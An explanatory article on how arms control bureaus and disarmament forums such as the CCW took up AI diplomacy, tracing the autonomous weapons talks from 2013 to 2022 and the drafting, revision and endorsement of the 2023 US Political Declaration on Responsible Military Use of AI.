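# Arms control diplomats and disarmament bodies in AI diplomacy

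## The offices and forums of arms control, and the kinds of AI they deal with

Arms control limits weapons, or their use, by agreement between states. Many foreign ministries have an arms control bureau that negotiates and oversees these agreements, and many governments also keep a disarmament delegation in Geneva. The officials in these offices gained their expertise working on nuclear warheads, nerve agents and landmines. Since 2013 they have also handled much of the diplomacy on AI in war, beginning with weapons that select their own targets. They have been much less involved in diplomacy on the general-purpose AI models that private companies build.

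Offices set up to deal with warheads and landmines also became responsible for AI. The reasons for this, and the limits of their remit, depend on the offices' daily work and on what each forum can decide.

### Inside an arms control bureau

The US State Department is a convenient example because Congress wrote so much of its arms control work into law. The United States Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (2010) defines arms control as the identification, verification, inspection, limitation, reduction or elimination of "armed forces and armaments of all kinds" under international agreement. This definition covers a drone that runs on software but not a company's language model, which is not an armament. The same chapter gives the Secretary of State primary responsibility for managing US participation in every international negotiation in the field.

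Most of the daily work is drafting. Before a meeting, an officer in the bureau writes instructions on what the delegation should support, what it should oppose and which words it may accept. Other offices then "clear" the draft, which means they sign off on it or send it back with changes. On weapons, the defence ministry's clearance matters a great deal. The delegation speaks from the cleared text, reports home, and asks for new instructions when the negotiation moves past the old ones. In the late 2000s, a single office in the US State Department did much of this work. Its mission statement, *Office of Multilateral Nuclear and Security Affairs (ISN/MNSA)*, lists day-to-day guidance to US missions abroad and coordination with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce and the intelligence agencies. Its officers also sat on US delegations to nearly all the forums described below.

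A delegation's instructions, or lack of them, can shape the outcome of talks. In November 2026, at talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, relays this as corridor talk. Some delegates thought it was a tactic, but whether or not it was, the word "negotiate" was removed from the text.

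Delegations also fight over mandates, because a working group may do only what its mandate permits. In 2023 the CCW parties told their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the working group of state delegations on autonomous weapons, to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the full text, including a proviso that the group should not prejudge the instrument's nature. Both states that wanted a treaty and states that did not could accept this wording.

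Delegations use working papers to present their own wording to the others. The CCW parties' meeting of November 2025 lasted one day and had no general debate, yet delegations submitted 19 papers, including one from Australia on behalf of 49 other states.

### The US bureau from 1961 to 2022

Congress first gave this work to an independent body, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which it created in 1961. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) lists the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among the agency's early accomplishments. Golan-Vilella's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus* recounts that Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, demanded ACDA's dissolution in exchange for a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Clinton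 administration agreed and folded the agency into the State Department in 1999.

The department then kept reorganizing these offices. It began with one bureau for arms control, which dealt with limits on existing arsenals, and one for nonproliferation, which tried to keep dangerous weapons from new owners. Congress added a bureau for verification and compliance in 2000. In 2005 the Bush administration merged the first two, arguing that the old structure belonged to an era of long negotiations with the Soviet Union. In 2009 the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the department could not show it had met all its objectives, partly because it had never clearly defined them.

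In 2010 the Obama administration moved several offices again and created the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC), which would write the US political declaration on military AI in 2023. AVC represented the United States at the Conference on Disarmament and the UN General Assembly and led on missile defence, space policy and chemical weapons. It was not large, since its predecessor had about 100 employees and the reorganisation affected fewer than 35 people across the State Department. Issues such as landmines and the arms trade stayed with the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, which was also the department's main link to the Pentagon. On paper, no single bureau was responsible for both conventional weapons and the UN forums that discussed them.

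Senator Richard Lugar opposed the 2010 change because he wanted a "wall of separation" between officials who negotiate agreements and officials who verify them, so that the Senate could trust what it was asked to approve. The department argued that a joint bureau would build verification into agreements from the start. Congress allowed the plan. In 2022, AVC, the nonproliferation bureau and Political-Military Affairs were still the three bureaus under one under secretary.

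### Who can decide what

The forums differ in who belongs, how they decide and what comes out at the end.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 states parties | Consensus | Protocols that bind the states joining them |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 member states | Consensus | Treaty texts, the last in 1996 |
| First Committee of the UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Vote, where consensus fails | Draft resolutions for the full Assembly |
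| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) | UN officials | No decisions on behalf of states | Secretariat support and publications |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) | Researchers | No decisions on behalf of states | Studies and advice |

The CCW is a framework convention, with general provisions in the main text and bans and restrictions in five separate protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States join each protocol separately. By UNODA's count in July 2023, Protocol I had 119 parties and Protocol V had 97. Any party may propose a new protocol on a conventional weapon that the existing ones leave out, which made it possible to take up autonomous weapons under the CCW. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, agreed before anyone had used them, is a precedent for acting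 early. Every five years or so the parties hold a Review Conference, where they can decide on new work.

The Conference on Disarmament was meant to be the world's standing forum for negotiating disarmament. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) reports that it has gone more than 25 years without substantive negotiations. Governments still post ambassadors to it, but those ambassadors work on other issues. Julian Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference, was chairing the CCW's Seventh Review Conference when it opened in November 2026 (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

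The First Committee handles disarmament and international security for the General Assembly, and it often puts proposals to a vote. At its 2025 session, it voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted. UNODA staff serve as the secretariat of CCW meetings. UNIDIR, an autonomous institute in Geneva, attends them as an observer. Its work on AI grew substantially after 2024.

Consensus means that no state formally objects. A state with reservations can put them on the record and still let a text through, but an objection from any state can stop a decision. In November 2022 the CCW parties had to decide how long the GGE would meet the following year. Most wanted 20 days and Russia did not, according to *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (Acheson, 2022). The group got ten days because nobody objected to that figure.

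The Arms Trade Treaty went through both procedures with the same text. States negotiated it in 2012 and 2013 at a UN conference that required consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final draft. Some delegations argued that overwhelming support amounted to consensus, but the conference president ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

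States can avoid the need for consensus by voting in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are generally recommendations, and no state has to join a treaty whose text the Assembly adopts. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear-weapon states had taken part in the negotiations. Ebo and Prizeman credit the CCW's consensus rule with keeping militarily significant states in the talks, but concede that it makes substantive progress difficult. Acheson, who writes for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, thinks the rule's drawbacks outweigh that benefit and that it mostly serves states that want to control the agenda. Much of the disagreement is about whether an international rule is worth having if the main military powers don't accept it.

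### Promises, treaties and checks

States can endorse a political declaration without becoming legally bound by it. A legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or a CCW protocol, creates obligations for the states that join.

Under the United States Code, nobody may commit the country to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through an act of Congress or the treaty power, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A political declaration creates no such legal commitment, so a bureau can draft one, clear it within the government and announce it. States also settle for political texts when they cannot agree on anything stronger. They first envisaged the 2001 UN conference on small arms as a negotiation on a binding instrument, but it produced a political programme of action.

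Confidence-building measures and verification are just as easy to mix up. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces mistrust and the risk of miscalculation, such as exchanging information or notifying a rival of a military exercise in advance. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, for example by sending inspectors to count a rival's missiles.

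Arms control bureaus do both kinds of work. AVC's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center relied on direct communications links with other governments. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* recommended a fully operational alternate site for those links. According to an earlier State Department description of their duties, verification staff joined delegations as advisers and gave the intelligence agencies guidance on what to collect.

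A government can easily publish a policy on weapons that use AI to select targets, but it is much harder to check that its armed forces follow the policy. An inspector would need to know what a drone's software allows it to do, and two drones that look identical may run different code.

### Autonomous weapons, military AI and frontier AI

"AI arms control" can refer to any of three quite different subjects.

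An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI in the modern sense. A drone that circles an area and dives at any radar signal matching its library can run on much simpler programming. A rule would have to regulate both the weapon and its use, including what it may attack, where and for how long, and whether a person can call it off. Diplomats usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and spent years working out what the phrase covers. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining it only in September 2026, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

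Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, including logistics, intelligence and decision support as well as weapons. Defence contractors build some of it, and ordinary software companies build a lot of the rest. A program that ranks possible targets for an officer to choose from is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, because a person makes the selection. Military AI offers no obvious object to ban, because the category also includes software that schedules truck repairs. A rule would mostly govern how armed forces test a system, how they train the people who use it, and how far a commander may rely on its recommendations. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, already applies to an attack, whatever software helped to plan it.

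Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A few companies build them, mainly with private money, and the public, businesses and governments use them. A rule would have to govern how these companies work, for instance by requiring them to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them against theft, or limit training.

The categories overlap. An army may buy a frontier model and put it inside a planning tool, or a manufacturer may build one into a weapon. An arms control bureau then has an interest in how the armed forces use the model, but its usual instruments cover little else. A CCW protocol could restrict the weapon, but it would give states no control over how the developer tests the model before selling it to other customers.

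## 2013 to 2022: autonomous weapons become the first AI issue for disarmament delegations

The first international debate on autonomous weapons took place in the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, had asked every state to suspend work on such weapons. By November the debate had moved to the CCW, where it stayed for the rest of the decade.

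### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Heyns's predecessor had raised the issue of autonomous weapons in 2010, to little response from governments. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, proposed national moratoria on testing, producing, transferring and using these weapons until states agreed on an international framework. He accepted that such a weapon might comply with international humanitarian law in some circumstances, especially if used alongside human soldiers. But he held that a human should make the decision to kill and be responsible for it, however well the machine performed.

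Heyns also argued for acting early. Governments able to build these weapons said they had no plans to use them, but he pointed out that armies had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then armed them once they expected an advantage from doing so.

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for an outright ban in November 2012, and a coalition of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April 2013 to press for one. When the Council debated Heyns's report on 30 May, 20 states spoke, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013), and none opposed further discussion. Pakistan wanted a ban. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the proposed moratorium, and only the United Kingdom rejected it. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by the British NGO Article 36, reported that the European Union thought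 existing law sufficient but wanted to continue the discussion in a UN arms control forum. Brazil and France named the CCW as the forum.

France did much of the persuading that followed. Its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired the annual meeting of the CCW's 117 parties, who agreed on 15 November to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the following May. Simon-Michel would report on it "under his own responsibility", so no delegation had to approve his account (*Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms*, Arms Control Today, 2013).

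### Why states chose a weapons treaty

States could have taken the subject outside the CCW. Heyns had proposed that the High Commissioner for Human Rights convene a panel of lawyers, roboticists, soldiers, diplomats and philosophers. Sweden, which sponsored the Council's resolution on his mandate, planned to include his recommendations in the 2014 text. A group of willing states could also have started its own treaty process, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions had done when they could not get those bans through the CCW.

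The CCW's main attraction was that its parties could add a protocol, as they had for blinding lasers. Its members also included the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, among them the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Because the CCW worked by consensus, a government that saw no need for new law could agree to talks knowing that it could block any result it disliked, which probably helps explain why so few objected in 2013.

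Stop Killer Robots welcomed the decision in *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013). It hoped for a sixth CCW protocol banning the weapons but added that work could also go on elsewhere, for instance in the Human Rights Council. Just Security's *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013) cautioned that opponents of new rules had also argued in the talks on landmines and cluster munitions that existing humanitarian law was enough.

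Moving to the CCW narrowed the subject. Heyns had been concerned with killing in peacetime as well as in war, but the CCW regulates weapons in armed conflict. Police use of autonomous weapons therefore dropped out of the main discussion, and some delegations had to argue for bringing human rights law back into it.

### The expert meetings and the people in the room

Delegates from 87 countries spent the first meeting, in May 2014, largely on lectures and questions. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists sessions on technology, ethics and sociology, law, and military operations. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, spoke on the concept of autonomy, and Paul Scharre, from a Washington think tank, asked whether existing weapons showed a trend towards more autonomy. Two robotics professors, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, then debated each other. Arkin had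 argued that robots might one day make war more humane, while Sharkey campaigned against letting them choose targets.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had done some of the preparatory work. In March it brought together officials from 21 states and 13 individual experts, including roboticists, jurists and ethicists, according to the ICRC's *Expert Meeting*. It gave the CCW delegates a summary in May.

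The main legal disagreement, over whether existing law was enough, was already visible. Matthew Waxman, a law professor and former George W. Bush administration official who spoke at the meeting, told the Arms Control Association that many states saw existing law as a robust framework for new weapons. Heyns thought the subject would need new legal concepts. France and the United States considered it too early even to define the weapons, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control.

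Governments had taken up the subject under a weapons treaty, so they sent the people who dealt with weapons. The delegation list of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2014) lists Australia's permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament as head of the Australian team. Argentina sent its ambassador in Geneva, a counsellor from the mission and two army colonels. Most chairs of the later talks were also ambassadors.

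Government lawyers had a natural role because many already reviewed new weapons for compliance with international humanitarian law. They knew how to ask whether a commander could use a weapon without unlawfully hitting civilians, and who would be held responsible if something went wrong. Machine learning made the first question harder to answer. In 2019 the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, warned that legal reviews might struggle with components that rely on machine learning to function.

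Most outside advice came from universities, think tanks, the ICRC and NGOs, and UNIDIR provided background papers. Engineers from leading AI research companies were much less prominent. In 2022 the official record's list of participants included no technology company, although the delegates thanked "industry" for its contributions.

### A formal group and eleven principles

The experts met again in April 2015 and April 2016 under Michael Biontino, a German ambassador. The 2016 meeting, their third, was the first at which they could agree on recommendations by consensus, and they recommended a more formal body. In December 2016, the *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) established that body, the GGE, named Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair and planned ten days of meetings for 2017. The group met for only five days that year, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the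 CCW*.

The group was "open-ended", so any CCW party could join and other states, international organizations and NGOs could attend. It could "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", but it had no authority to negotiate a treaty. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the parties kept the mandate broad on purpose because, after three years of informal talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was, and so about what might solve it.

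In 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW parties adopted the full list that November. States affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that they must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Under the principles, humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles also provide that states should assess risks during design and testing, and consider how to protect the weapons from hackers and terrorists.

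Some of the principles were about the talks themselves. States agreed that policy should not treat machines as people or hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. They also affirmed that the CCW was an appropriate forum because it sought to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. That wording helped those who wanted to keep the subject out of the General Assembly or a separate treaty process.

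The principle added in 2019 covers "human–machine interaction", which should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. States could not agree on how much control a person must have, or at what stage. Most delegations spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement" and insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from that year's report. The principles do not define autonomous weapons or ban any type of them. States affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could accept all eleven and still oppose a treaty.

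France and Germany nevertheless tried to give the list more weight by presenting it as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping they led. The NGO Article 36 (2019) drew attention to this relabelling and noted that the 2019 version was only one paragraph longer than the 2018 version.

### What the different camps wanted

The campaign and the states closest to it considered autonomous weapons unacceptable in themselves. In 2013, Pakistan had asked for a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch argued that the weapons would breach the Martens Clause, a rule of humanitarian law that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience". Austria, Brazil and Mexico also thought that ethics required a person to be directly involved in decisions to use force, though not all three framed their position as a total ban.

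Another group of states wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats came to call the "two-tiered approach". In its narrowest form, it would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully and set rules for how armed forces design and operate all others. The ICRC, Argentina and Palestine wanted to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This would outlaw a drone that seeks out and attacks soldiers but could still allow an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles.

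The United States, Russia, Australia and Israel, among others, held that existing law was sufficient. The US delegation argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. It could also cite a 2012 Pentagon directive that required commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The head of the delegation repeated that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the substance before deciding whether to make it binding through a treaty.

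Russia agreed that autonomy might help armed forces follow the law, but it disagreed about what the talks should cover. It wanted the group to discuss future weapons with advanced AI, and it did not regard the high level of automation in many existing weapons as a problem. At a late-night session in August 2019, its delegates frustrated others in the room by insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of the weapons under discussion.

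India put more weight on military balance. It told the United Nations First Committee in 2014 that the CCW should strengthen humanitarian law while taking account of states' military needs. In 2019 India suggested that the ability to learn, or to redefine its own objective, should be a key characteristic in defining an autonomous weapon. Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. For example, the definition might exclude a drone that selects targets from a fixed library.

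### The Sixth Review Conference, December 2021

The group met for 20 days in 2021 to prepare recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference. Its chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, drafted a text that he hoped all sides could accept, but they did not, and he had to issue it as his own summary. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, attributes much of the failure to Russia, India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. Cuba had supported a moratorium in 2013, so opposing this text did not always mean opposing regulation.

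The conference therefore had little to build on. The parties reaffirmed that humanitarian law applies, and that no one may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering. They renewed the group's mandate with small changes. The group would now "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of existing CCW protocols. The mandate also mentioned "other options" and committed nobody to negotiate, though supporters of a treaty could read the reference to protocols as an opening.

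Delegates then argued about how many days to meet in 2022. Acheson (2021), in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, reports that Russia refused to allow more than ten and answered appeals with "our position has not changed". The United States wanted two more. Spain asked why one delegation should prevail when everyone else could agree. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, jointly asked governments to invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom".

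The Japan Times assigned responsibility differently, naming Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked progress towards binding rules. The two accounts are compatible because both countries resisted a treaty but were willing to discuss voluntary principles, whereas Russia also resisted most of the draft and extra time to discuss it. Acheson suspected that some other reluctant states stayed silent because Russia's resistance made their own unnecessary.

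### Ten papers and no negotiating mandate

The group's first session of 2022 opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations used the first day to condemn the invasion. Russia asked for a postponement, partly because sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument, the new chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, made the session informal so that delegates could discuss one another's proposals outside the normal rules.

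States submitted ten papers that year. Two dealt mainly with how to proceed, and the other eight set out what their sponsors wanted.

| Sponsors | View of existing law | Outcome sought |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom and Russia, in separate papers | Sufficient | Voluntary steps to help states comply |
| United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and United Kingdom | Sufficient | Non-binding principles and good practices |
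| China, and separately France, Germany and six other European states | Insufficient | Two-tiered approach, legal form left open |
| Chile and Mexico | Insufficient | Legally binding instrument |
| Argentina and ten other states | Insufficient | A sixth CCW protocol, with a draft text |
| Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries | Insufficient | Legally binding instrument |

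The camps were closer on substance than they appear. All the papers treated humanitarian law as the baseline and human decision-making as necessary for accountability. Even the United States and its co-sponsors acknowledged that their principles could be compatible with a two-tiered approach. Boulanin concluded that the gap between governments had narrowed and that most could accept such an approach, though they still disagreed on whether to put it in a treaty.

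Very little of this reached the final report. In July Damico proposed language on limits to the weapons' design and use, and on the human involvement that the law requires. Russia spent much of the session raising points of procedure, often about the role of NGOs, and Cuba and India sometimes joined in. By the last evening the delegates had cut most of the draft. They agreed to "intensify" their consideration of proposals in 2023 and otherwise left the mandate nearly unchanged.

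The result revived the question of whether to leave the CCW. Campaigners had threatened since 2019 to take the subject to the General Assembly or to a separate treaty process if the talks had not made real progress by 2021. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin had pointed out that a separate treaty process would need a state to lead it and pay for much of it. None of the technologically advanced military powers that wanted progress had offered.

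After nearly a decade of meetings, the delegations had agreed on eleven principles but had no mandate to negotiate. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists the options states had proposed, from legally binding instruments to no further legal measures, without recommending any.

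## 2023 to 2026: the US declaration on military AI and the bureau that wrote it

On 16 February 2023, three months after the CCW parties agreed to hold ten days of talks that year, the US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which needed no other country's consent. It appeared under the name of AVC, the department's arms control bureau. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary who oversaw the bureau, announced it at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The declaration listed twelve practices for armed forces that build or use AI. Most of them apply to any military software, so the declaration covered much more than the autonomous weapons that delegates had been discussing in Geneva.

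### Pentagon policy in diplomatic form

Most of the declaration's content came from the Defense Department. A law-journal note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), traces it to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and the five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO published very similar principles in 2021. In The Hague, Jenkins called the US approach "responsible speed", meaning pursuing the benefits of AI while keeping to the law of war.

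The other main source was Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The department issued a revised version on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit. Under the directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before they reach the forces. The declaration also asks for senior oversight, but of all military AI with "high-consequence applications". It would probably cover a program that recommends targets, whereas the directive's reviews are for weapons.

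Shawn Steene, the Pentagon's senior adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped draft the declaration. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) went through the final text paragraph by paragraph and identified the Pentagon rules behind it. Jenks, an army legal adviser, had no part in the drafting.

Borrowing from existing policy made the declaration easier to clear with the Pentagon, which must approve anything an arms control bureau says about weapons and was unlikely to object to its own rules. The United States could also endorse the declaration without changing much at home, and NATO allies would recognise most of the wording. But other governments might see it as an invitation to adopt American policy. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, later insisted that Washington was not trying to impose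 its standards on countries with different institutions and levels of technology.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

The State Department revised the declaration during 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprints the twelve practices in the February version. The final version has ten measures, followed by six commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives this version in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) and dates it to 9 November.

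| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | Ensure that armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Legal reviews | Take "effective" steps so that forces use AI "only" in line with the law | Take "appropriate" steps so that forces use AI in line with the law; consider using AI to protect civilians |
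| Nuclear weapons | Maintain human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | No provision |
| Senior oversight | Oversee "all" high-consequence military AI | Oversee high-consequence military AI "effectively and appropriately" |
| Bias | Take "deliberate" steps to minimise unintended bias | Take "proactive" steps to minimise it |
| Care by personnel | Exercise appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Exercise appropriate care |
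| Records | Keep methods, data, design and documentation auditable | Keep them transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Teach users and approving officers what a system can and cannot do | The same, and reduce the risk of automation bias |
| Purpose | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Unchanged |
| Testing | Test throughout a system's life; monitor systems that keep learning | Test throughout its life; check, for example by monitoring, that safety features still work |
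| Safeguards | Build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | Adopt appropriate safeguards, of which that ability is an example |
| Further talks | Continue discussions, including on exports of military AI | Continue discussions, now as a commitment; no mention of exports |

Many of these edits give governments more room. A lawyer can defend a step as "appropriate" more easily than as "effective". Under the February text, states were to design systems that somebody could shut down, but the November text made shutdown one of several possible safeguards. Steene and Jenks offer a reasonable defence of this change. They argue that because the measure covers every kind of military AI, from payroll programs to armed drones, the strictness of the safeguards should depend on how serious a failure would be.

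It is harder to explain why the final text no longer includes "appropriate levels of human judgment", the best-known phrase in US policy on autonomous weapons. The phrase came from the 2012 directive and fitted the US position in Geneva. Under the final text, personnel should still be trained so that they can make "context-informed judgments".

The revised November text lets only a state's own defence personnel inspect the records of a system's data and design. This matters a good deal for verification, because "auditable" might otherwise have meant that outsiders could inspect them. Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not intend anyone else to have access.

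A few changes added to the text. The training measure now mentions automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking it through. On unintended bias, the drafters replaced the Pentagon's "deliberate" with NATO's "proactive", which hardly alters the meaning but suggests that allies had a hand in the text. The six commitments are also new in form. Unlike the measures, which set out what states "should" do, they list what endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures, make their endorsement public, release "appropriate information" about implementation, support other efforts towards responsible use, keep meeting, and encourage other states to take part.

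The revised text was therefore looser in many details but clearer about what would follow. That is roughly what one would expect if the bureau had spent the months between versions asking other governments what they could sign.

### What happened to the nuclear clause

Under the February text, states should maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made the same commitment in a 2022 working paper, according to SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025).

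The clause attracted more press attention than anything else in the declaration. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described it as a call to keep AI out of decisions on nuclear use altogether, and noted that Directive 3000.09 did not mention nuclear weapons. The clause was narrower than that, requiring people to stay in control of the critical steps. An armed force could still use AI to sort satellite images for the officers who warn of an attack.

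By November the clause had gone. Steene and Jenks do not mention the deletion, and the State Department does not explain it in its public material on the final text. One guess is that the clause was dropped because it applied directly only to the nine states that have or probably have nuclear weapons, while the bureau was trying to enlist dozens of others. Another is that it could have raised awkward questions for allies that depend on American nuclear protection but take no part in decisions to use the weapons.

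The principle survived elsewhere. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records. China never endorsed the declaration, so the bureau's text could not have secured its agreement on this point. Congress also wrote a version of the principle into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, under which military AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions.

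### Who endorsed it, and who did not

The State Department announced no endorsements for more than eight months. Vice President Kamala Harris then named 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, as governments gathered in Britain for the first AI safety summit. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use* reported that 45 countries had joined the United States by 13 November. A Pentagon news report of 22 November, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), put the total at 47. By 9 January 2024 it was 51, including the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). One more state signed up during a meeting in Maryland on 19 and 20 March, which brought the total to 54.

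Officials often said that the list of endorsers went beyond the "usual suspects", which was partly true. The U.S. State Department (2023) named Libya, Malawi, Morocco and San Marino as endorsers, alongside Japan and most of NATO. Ukraine, which was using AI in war, had also joined by March 2024.

The countries that did not endorse the declaration matter more than those that did. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out 'responsible AI'* (2024) noted that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries had stayed out. China had accepted other non-binding texts on AI, including the call to action at the Hague summit and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, so it did not object to such texts in general. But the Carnegie Council (2024) confirmed that China still had not endorsed the US declaration as of September 2024. Analysts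 whom Wang consulted thought that Beijing preferred multilateral discussions to agreeing limits on its military options.

The eleven CCW principles of 2019 are vaguer than the declaration and took years to agree, but Russia, China and India accepted them. The bureau obtained a more detailed text in months from states that mostly agreed with it already. If the aim was to reduce the danger of two rival forces misreading each other's machines, the necessary governments did not take part.

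### The Maryland meeting and its working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary in March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) counted 161 representatives, some of them online, from 60 countries. Of these, 46 had endorsed the declaration and 14 were observers. The State Department organised the meeting with the Pentagon and a security studies centre at the university. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary whose bureau had written the declaration, spoke on the first day and Mortelmans on the second. The bureau had by then changed its name to Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability (ADS).

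The meeting was private, and much of it was practical. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the principles into national policy. The Pentagon's AI office demonstrated its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials who buy or build these systems. Participants repeatedly raised the problem of bias in data, which in a war could lead a system to mistake civilians for fighters.

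A State Department official thought even the invitations were useful, because each government had to work out which of its agencies dealt with military AI and whom to send. Some sent people from science and technology agencies as well as diplomats and military officers. Delegations in Geneva had consisted largely of disarmament diplomats, lawyers and soldiers.

The participants also set up three working groups for the following year, as Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported:

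- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which took the most technical measures: defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- Canada and Portugal led on accountability, including training and documentation.
- Austria led on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

The groups were to report to a second plenary in 2025, at a place still to be decided. The United States hoped for a meeting every year after that, with different endorsing states as hosts.

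Stewart defended the closed format. The United Nations brought every country together on every issue, she told Breaking Defense, and summits such as the one in The Hague included activists and other outsiders. The declaration gave governments somewhere to discuss their difficulties in private. Officials may well be franker about a failed test if no campaigner is listening, but the privacy also prevents outsiders from judging how much the working groups got done.

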